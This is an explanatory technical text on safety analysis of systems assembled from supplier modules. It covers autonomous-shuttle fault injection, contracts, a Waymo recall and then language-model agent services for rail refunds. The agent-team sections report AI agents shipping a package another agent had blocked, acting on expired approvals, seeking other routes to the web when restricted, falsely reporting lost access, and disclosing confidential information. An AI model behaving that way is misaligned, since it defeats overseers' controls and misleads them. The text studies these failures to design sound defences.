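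A power cut tests only total failure. A camera can also keep sending its last image with fresh time stamps, which needs its own test because the reports still arrive on time. For partial failures, Possenti and colleagues have released a toolkit with up to four severity levels per fault, from mild to extreme. It applies each fault to consecutive frames and can leave the frames before and after clean for comparison. It injects at most one fault per frame, so the integrator must arrange most combinations separately. If the integrator deletes the dummy from both the camera's and the radar's reports, the shuttle is expected to hit the dummy at 8 m/s. This test belongs in simulation, where it confirms a cut set in the fault tree.

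### Results from complete driving systems

Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, report fault-injection tests of a modular driving system with learned camera perception, a learned planner and a conventional controller. The system ran on a small embedded computer connected to the CARLA simulator. In one set of tests, engineers wrote the scenarios by hand and dropped a share of the camera frames. The table shows how often the car completed its task:

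| Frames dropped | Following a vehicle | Sharp turn | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 100% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 54.6% |

Lost frames barely affect a car that is following another vehicle but cause nearly half of the overtaking runs to fail, so the FMEA row for this fault needs a separate entry for each manoeuvre. The shuttle's pass criteria are based on speed and stopping distance rather than task completion, because a car can fail its task safely, for example by giving up overtaking.

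The tests also flipped single bits in the processors to imitate hardware faults. Errors in the controller did the most harm and errors in perception the least, which Yuan and Kurdahi attribute to the controller's direct effect on steering and braking. Because the tests imitated only hardware faults, this ranking does not apply to a detector that misses people while its hardware works.

The study mainly aimed to have a language model write the tests. About 89% of its test programs for the modular system compiled and ran, compared with 55% before the researchers refined it. They estimate that preparation takes 10 minutes per type of fault instead of 12 hours. The generated tests gave somewhat different results from the handwritten ones. With 10% of frames dropped, the car completed 62% of overtaking runs in the generated tests and 55% in the handwritten tests. Generated tests can help an integrator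 find weak points, but they are a poor source of failure rates.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues inserted misperceptions directly between perception and control. They simulated 18,356 attempts to cross an intersection without traffic lights and injected misperceptions into 9,661 of them. Missed vehicles, phantom vehicles, blind regions, angular errors and delays of about 0.29 or 0.58 s all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Errors in the distance of other vehicles did not, but they reduced the closest distance between vehicles, so the shuttle's test team should record near misses as well as collisions. The simulated perception was the simulator's own data with errors added, so the study measures how sensitive the controller is to such errors, not how often a real detector makes them.

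### Finding the broken contract

After a failed test, each supplier can blame another. Graebener, Incer and Murray (2025), in *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use assume-guarantee contracts to settle the question. Their software combines the module contracts into one for the whole system and records which module-level lines each system-level guarantee depends on. When a test violates a system guarantee, the diagnosis works backward:

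1. Look up the module guarantees behind the violated one.
2. Check them against the recorded data.
3. If a module broke a guarantee while its assumptions held, name that module as faulty.
4. If one of its assumptions was violated, find the module that should have made it true, and repeat the check there.

Their example is Alice, the car that Caltech entered in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a driverless-vehicle competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In a scenario loosely based on its test drives, Alice approaches an intersection where other cars are already waiting. Braking tilts its lidars towards the ground, and they briefly stop detecting the cars. Once Alice has stopped, the lidars detect the cars again, but the software treats them as new arrivals, so Alice drives into the intersection out of turn.

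In the model, the perception module guarantees to report the waiting cars correctly whenever visibility is good. The planner guarantees to update Alice's place in the queue from those reports, and the tracker lets Alice move only when it is first. Visibility was good, but perception missed the cars for one time step. The planner and the tracker followed their contracts, so the diagnosis is that perception failed.

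The method selected 50 of 656 contract lines for checking, or 7.6%. That percentage overstates the saving, because the researchers had added 600 lines about unrelated functions to imitate a larger system. Only 56 lines concerned the queue, and the method selected nearly all of them.

The result also depends on how the supplier worded the contract. The perception module's contract assumed only good visibility. If its supplier had also limited the tilt, as supplier A does for the shuttle's camera, braking would have violated that assumption and the diagnosis would have moved on to another module. Graebener and colleagues acknowledge that a broken guarantee can result from either a faulty module or a contract that describes the module's conditions of use badly. The best repair may also be in a module that broke no contract. Alice's planner broke none, but if it had remembered the cars for a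 few seconds, Alice would have kept waiting.

To use the method, the shuttle's integrator needs several things from its suppliers:

- contracts in a logical form that software can evaluate;
- recordings of the signals at every module boundary, with time stamps from a common clock;
- recordings of the conditions each supplier assumes, such as light and camera tilt.

The researchers' proof that the method finds the faulty module assumes a complete log. For a detector, the log must include the pedestrians' actual positions, which the test team knows on a track but has to reconstruct on a public road. The method does not detect two faults that cancel each other out. If a faulty module violates another module's assumptions, the method also can't determine whether the second module is faulty. Contracts for learned detectors pose a further problem because they specify an error rate, so a single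 miss does not break a contract that allows the detector to miss one pedestrian in 1,000.

### Why retraining moves the errors

Suppose supplier A responds to a failed test by retraining the detector. In ordinary software, an engineer can compare two versions line by line and often confine the effects of a change. In a neural network, the same parameters process every scene, so training on more winter images can alter how the network handles a wheelchair in summer. Invented results for two versions on the same 100,000 encounters show how the average can hide this:

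| Encounters | Number | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on foot, ordinary light | 90,000 | 60 | 20 |
| People on foot, low sun | 9,000 | 18 | 10 |
| Wheelchair users | 1,000 | 2 | 50 |
| All | 100,000 | 80 | 80 |

Both versions miss 0.08% of people, within the 0.1% that the fault tree allows. But if one pedestrian in 50 near the hospital uses a wheelchair, the new version misses about 0.13% of people there, which exceeds the limit. Supplier A should therefore report, for each group, how many people the new version misses that the old one found.

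The integrator can keep some of its earlier work and has to redo the rest:

| Work | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Contract | Update the version, range, timing and meaning of the confidence scores |
| FMEA | Measure the miss rate again for each triggering condition, and look for new conditions |
| Fault tree | Keep the gates and replace the camera's miss rate |
| Shared failures | Count again how many of the people the camera misses the radar also misses |
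| Degraded modes | Recheck the 7.1 m/s limit, which depends on the detector's range |
| Monitors | Reset the thresholds, and retrain any monitor that learned from the old version's misses |
| Closed-loop and fault-injection tests | Repeat |
| Hardware tests of the brakes and radar | Keep |

After a camera update, the radar may miss a larger share of the people whom the camera misses. Testers can easily forget to recount these shared failures because the radar has not changed.

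Automation makes it practical to repeat these tests. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes a test system for an autonomous racing car. The system starts, ends and analyses simulations automatically, can inject faults, and is part of the team's software pipeline.

### Safety cases in parts

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. In a modular safety case, each module has its own argument for a few published claims, and the integrator's argument relies only on those claims. If supplier C changes a valve and can still show that the brakes slow the shuttle at 4 m/s² within 0.2 s of a command, the integrator can keep the rest of the argument. Railway signalling engineers already work similarly. The European standard EN 50129 distinguishes the safety case for a generic product from the one for a specific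 installation.

This works less well for a retrained detector, because some claims in the integrator's argument depend on several modules at once. Supplier A, for example, cannot promise how often the radar will miss the same people that its camera misses. The integrator has to list such claims separately and check them after every update.

Conditional safety certificates go further by attaching different guarantees to different conditions. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp of the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE developed them for systems whose parts may first meet in use, such as a tractor and an implement from another manufacturer. Engineers do the safety analysis beforehand. At integration or during operation, the system checks the conditions and uses the strongest guarantee that applies. A certificate for the shuttle's detector might contain these lines:

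| Conditions | Guaranteed range | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approved version, at least 1,000 lux, clean lens, tilt correct to 0.2° | 15 m | 8 m/s |
| The same, but darker and with headlamps on | 9 m | 6 m/s |
| Anything else | None | The planner treats the camera as lost |

A conditional certificate is unreliable if its list of conditions is incomplete. If Alice's perception module had carried a certificate that listed only visibility as a condition, the certificate would have remained valid while the lidars pointed at the ground. Published uses of conditional certificates have mostly been research demonstrations, and it is unclear whether any authority has relied on one to approve a road vehicle with a learned detector.

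### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses after a software change, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed. The release, dated 20 August 2025, changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. The cars already had a function that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, this function sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. A test of the prediction module alone could easily have missed this, because the harm came from how the older function used the predictions.

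Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It reported 12 police citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Waymo also tested its software on the Austin school district's buses in December, but the incidents continued. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and queried remote assistance about whether it was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed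 the bus.

In the shuttle's STPA table, this would be a "drive on" command given when it is unsafe to proceed. The recall report describes a different cause of the same violation, in which the car's own software decides to proceed. Removing one cause leaves the other in place, so a test of the fix has to cover the hazard as well as the cause engineers found.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents reported during its earlier investigation had happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

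The fix may still have helped, even though most of the reported incidents came after it. The faulty release had been in broad use for only about two months when Waymo completed the fix, and people may have reported more incidents once they knew about the problem. A fair comparison needs the number of violations per stopped school bus before and after the fix, which neither NHTSA's notice nor Waymo's statement gives. Citations also undercount violations, because someone has to observe and report each one. NHTSA has yet to establish how many of the later incidents were caused by the original software problem, by remote staff or by something else. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March 2026.

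### What an assessor should ask to see

- For every severe FMEA row, the predicted effect, the measured effect and the recording of the test, or the reason why nobody tested it.
- The failed runs, with what the integrator changed after each one.
- Tests of silent failures and of two failures at once, as well as tests with unplugged parts.
- A log of a failed test that is complete enough for an outsider to work out which contract was broken.
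- For each new detector version, the people whom the old version found and the new one misses, by group and condition.
- The claims that depend on more than one module, with the software versions for which the integrator last checked them.
- For each condition in a contract or certificate, the sensor or person that checks it on the road.
- For each fix, a test of every known path to the hazard, including the answers of remote staff.
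- The rate of the hazardous event per opportunity, before and after the fix.

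## Applying the procedure to systems built from language models

Companies also assemble software services from language models that different suppliers trained and tested. Suppose a railway company uses such a service to handle refund claims for late trains. The railway company is the integrator. Company E's model plans the work, and company F's model retrieves the refund conditions. The planner can call tools, which are ordinary programs that look up bookings, send emails and pay refunds. Company G's model checks each refund before payment. The figures in this example are invented, as they were in the shuttle example.

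A claim takes five steps: understand the passenger's message, find the conditions, look up the booking, calculate the refund and fill in the payment order. If each step is right 98% of the time, errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the share of correct refunds is

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904, or 90.4%.

About 96 refunds in 1,000 are therefore wrong before the check, even though every supplier can truthfully report 98%. A checker that catches 80% of these errors leaves 0.2 × 9.6% ≈ 1.9% wrong. But suppose the checker has the same blind spot as the other models on half of the errors. It then misses all of that half and a fifth of the rest:

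0.5 × 9.6% + 0.5 × 0.2 × 9.6% ≈ 5.8%.

Company G's test report may not show the difference, because G could have measured its 80% on errors that other models made or that its staff planted. The railway company needs to know how many of this service's own errors the checker catches.

### What carries over and what does not

The railway company can fix boundaries and write contracts as the shuttle's integrator did. It can also fill in an FMEA table, with the same distinction between total, degraded and silent failures:

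| Module | Failure mode | Effect | Means of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner (E) | No answer | The claim waits | Error message or time limit |
| Retriever (F) | Returns only the first page of the conditions | Passengers covered by an exception get too little | Page count |
| Retriever (F) | Returns last year's conditions | The refund is wrong, and the checker approves it because it reads the same document | Date of the document, checked by an ordinary program |

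Silent failures deserve most of the attention. In the multi-agent systems tested for *MAESTRO* (2026), about 75% of failures were plausible-looking but unusable answers that came with no error message.

A stable specification is harder to get for a language model because it can handle the same request differently each time, whereas the shuttle's detector gives the same output for the same image. *Claw-Eval* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.3% of a set of general tasks at least once in three tries, but only 75.2% in all three, so the result changed between tries on about 16% of the tasks. A contract for the planner should therefore state how often the planner succeeds on repeated tries, and the acceptance test should run each case several times.

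The service also has no equivalent of the shuttle's stopping distance, which set a deadline for detecting a failure. The shuttle's speed made that deadline achievable. A refund can leave the account at once, and the planner can repeat the same error on hundreds of claims before anyone notices, so the railway company has to create its own safety margin. If it holds every payment for 24 hours, a check every morning is fast enough to stop a wrong one. A daily limit on total payments works somewhat like a speed limit, because it caps the loss before somebody reacts. Neither measure helps with emails, which the company can't recall once they are sent.

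### How often models make the same mistake

The 5.8% depends on the guess that the checker shares half the blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A model used to grade others also overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake.

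Judging answers is closer to the checker's job. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each model was right on 91 to 93% of the pairs, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. At an error rate of about 8%, when one judge was wrong, another was also wrong roughly 60% of the time. So half is a reasonable guess for the refund service, although these models judged other models' responses and not each other's work.

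The evidence is mixed. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models at checking whether an agent's work met stated criteria. Their wrong verdicts overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. How reassuring this is depends on how often each model was wrong. If overlap means the items two models both got wrong as a fraction of those either got wrong, chance alone would produce 16% when each model errs on 28% of items. If each errs on only 10%, chance would produce about 5%, so an overlap of 16% would be three times the chance level.

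A weaker checker can be better if it fails on different claims. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open-weight ones (which anyone can download), compared with 0.42 between leading models from different companies. A checker that catches only 60% of errors of every kind would leave 0.4 × 9.6% ≈ 3.8% of refunds wrong instead of 5.8%. It would probably also reject more correct refunds, since the smaller models were right on only about 66% of the pairs.

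Adding models and taking a vote may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but a wrong answer often got more votes.

Measuring models in pairs can also understate how often all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 maths problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, so no vote among them could have solved those problems. That is 5.2% of the total, whereas a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, the true share could lie anywhere between 3% and 8%.

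The railway company can search for shared causes in the same way as the shuttle's integrator. Its list of shared items still includes base models and training data, but the documents and instructions that several models read come first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that combining models from different suppliers does not correct a wrong specification. If the planner and the checker both read last year's refund conditions, they can produce the same wrong amount without either model making an error. The checker therefore needs separate access to the current conditions and the original booking.

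### Failure lists from recorded runs

The best-known list of failures for such systems is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which a team led by Mert Cemri and Melissa Pan at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2025. The team analysed about 150 recorded runs by hand, sorted the failures into 14 modes and checked that different annotators applied the labels consistently. A language model then labelled a larger collection, which comprises 1,642 runs from seven software frameworks according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). The modes fall into three classes:

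| Class | Example in the refund service |
|---|---|
| System design | The planner looks up the same booking again and again |
| Misalignment between agents | The planner asks for the refund conditions and then ignores the reply |
| Task verification | The checker confirms that the payment order is complete, but not that the amount is right |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, in attempts to repair such systems, better prompts brought limited gains on persistent failures. Changing which component checks what, or dividing the roles differently, worked better with the same underlying model.

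Newer models still often fail at verification, even when they work alone. *CLI-Universe* (2026) classifies the failures of four strong models on terminal tasks, using a different set of classes. Verification was the largest class for each model, at 47 to 60% of failures. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly ran checks that were too shallow, while GPT-5.3-Codex mostly skipped checks or checked the wrong thing. These failures need different remedies, because a rule that forces a model to run a check does not make the check thorough. Another language model classified the failures, so the exact shares are uncertain.

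The refund service more closely resembles the systems that Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues studied in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026). They recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations and could not see each other's files. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. The 20 failure modes they found involved discovering what other agents can do, keeping records consistent, verifying claims and following the rules.

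No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One lead agent accepted another agent's quotations and reported four sources with no contradictions, without opening any of them. Another agent reported that it had no web access because its usual browser was off, although it could reach the web through a different program. Checks took place only where the system enforced them. In the refund service, an ordinary program should therefore compare the amount in each payment order with the booking, regardless of what the models report to each other.

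A correct final result can also hide a failure. In one negotiation over compensation for a service outage, the two agents filed matching agreements that passed all ten outcome checks, but the seller's agent had disclosed confidential information while negotiating. The study relied partly on automatic labelling, and Shekkizhar and colleagues claim only that these failures occur, not how often.

The railway company can start from such a list but will need to add to it. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, had language models draw up failure lists from the recorded runs of systems in six domains. On average, two lists shared only 14% of their combined entries. MAST was still useful as a basis for feedback. A coding agent given such feedback solved 68% of a set of tasks, compared with 70% using a list made from its own runs and 60% using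 free-text criticism. A list adapted to a particular system mainly adds failures specific to a role or subject, which for the railway company might include applying season-ticket conditions to a single fare.

### Harmless apart, dangerous together

Checking that each agent is harmless does not, in general, let the integrator skip analysing the whole service. Spera proves this in *Safety is Non-Compositional* (preprint, March 2026). The paper describes each agent by its capabilities and adds rules for what further capabilities they make possible in combination. A set of capabilities is safe if no forbidden capability can be reached from it, however many times the rules are applied.

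The smallest counterexample needs three capabilities and one rule:

- Agent 1 has capability u₁, such as reading passengers' bank details.
- Agent 2 has capability u₂, such as sending email to any address.
- Whoever has both u₁ and u₂ also has f, the forbidden capability of sending bank details to strangers.

The rule for reaching f requires both u₁ and u₂. Agent 1 lacks u₂ and agent 2 lacks u₁, so neither can reach f alone, but together they can. Two sets of capabilities can therefore each be safe while their union is not, so checking each agent separately does not, in general, guarantee that the whole system is safe.

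The problem arises because the rule needs two capabilities at once. If every rule needed only one, the agents together could reach nothing that one of them couldn't reach alone, and separate checks would be enough. Spera found rules that need several capabilities in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two collections of tool-using tasks. Such combinations are therefore common, though this doesn't show that they are dangerous. Spera acknowledges that the mathematical point is old, and security engineers have long known that two permissions combined can open a path that neither opens alone.

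A particular system can still be safe despite the proof. The same paper gives a joint check, which lists the smallest unsafe combinations of capabilities and tests whether the agents' combined capabilities contain any of them. Suppose that reading bank details and emailing any address is the only such combination in the refund service. If the railway company limits the email tool to the address in the passenger's booking, this removes u₂ and the service passes the check. Finding every smallest unsafe combination can be very hard in a large system, but computing what a given set of capabilities can reach is fast.

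A service that passes the check is safe only with respect to the written rules. The check also doesn't include probabilities, so the service can pass and still pay 5.8% of refunds wrongly. The proof doesn't affect the contracts used for the shuttle, because the integrator compares them with each other instead of accepting each module's own report.

### When the supplier changes a hosted model

Companies E, F and G run their models on their own computers, and the railway company uses them over the internet. A supplier can therefore replace a model overnight without changing its name or interface. Supplier A's retraining raised the same problem for the shuttle, but the integrator could keep the old detector until it had tested the new one. For a hosted model, the contract has to secure that option by requiring the supplier to keep a dated version unchanged and to give enough notice before retiring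 it.

The railway company should also run a fixed set of test claims every day, in case a change arrives without notice, and the set needs to be large. If an update raises the error rate of one step from 2% to 4%, the expected number of errors in 100 claims rises from two to four, a difference that could easily arise by chance. In 1,000 claims it rises from 20 to 40, which is unlikely to happen by chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly notes that a single success with the new model proves no more than a single failure with the old one.

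Better models do not necessarily make the service better. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring the dependence between models again whenever one of them changes. Suppose updates by E and F raise every step from 98% to 98.5%, so that only 7.3% of refunds are wrong before the check. If the new models now share 80% of their errors with the checker instead of half, the share that gets through is

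0.8 × 7.3% + 0.2 × 0.2 × 7.3% ≈ 6.1%,

compared with 5.8% before. Each supplier would correctly report an improvement. Since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, the railway company should test for this case.

An update can also add a capability, such as opening web pages. The railway company then has to repeat the joint check of capabilities, even if the model's answers to the test claims have not changed.

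### Partial functions for software agents

The railway company needs degraded modes for the days when a model is missing, has changed or has started to make more errors.

| Mode | When to use it | What the service can still promise | How to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only operation | The checker is unavailable, or the daily test shows more errors | It drafts decisions for staff and changes no records | The service loses its credentials for payments and email |
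| Human approval | A supplier has introduced a new model version | It pays no refund that a member of staff has not approved | The payment tool requires a valid approval |
| Smaller set of tools | The retriever is unavailable | It pays fixed refunds for trains more than an hour late and passes on all other claims | An ordinary program sets the amount, and the planner can call only the booking and payment tools |

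The tools must enforce these limits, because instructing the model is not enough. In one run that Shekkizhar and colleagues describe, an agent responsible for security marked a malicious software package as blocked, and the agent responsible for the release shipped it anyway. Other agents acted on expired approvals, or looked for another way onto the web when their access was restricted. The payment tool should therefore accept each approval for only one amount and one recipient, and only for a short time.

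Read-only operation can also cause harm, because a tool that only fetches web pages can reveal a passenger's details if the planner writes them into the address it requests. In this mode, the railway company should allow the service to read only from a fixed list of the company's own systems.

Human approval is limited by time, as company D's remote help was. If staff need two minutes per claim, 1,000 claims a day take about 33 hours, more than four people can do in an eight-hour day. The railway company might require approval only for refunds above €50. If 15% of claims exceed that amount, the work falls to five hours a day, and the daily payment limit has to restrict losses from errors in the rest. Staff also need to see the booking and the current conditions, because if they see only the planner's summary, they will tend to miss the same errors as the checker.

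*The Ineliminable Anchor* suggests human checks in three places, which match the classes of MAST: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for a finished task. Approving individual payments covers only the last. Someone should also approve every change to the refund conditions, since one wrong document affects every claim that depends on it.

Reducing the number of tools has the clearest theoretical support. Spera proves that every subset of a safe set of capabilities is also safe, so a service that passed the joint check cannot fail it because tools were removed. But the model includes only capabilities that enable others, not safeguards. If the railway company removes the tool that cancels held payments, the service still passes the check, but nobody can stop a wrong refund during the 24 hours it is held.
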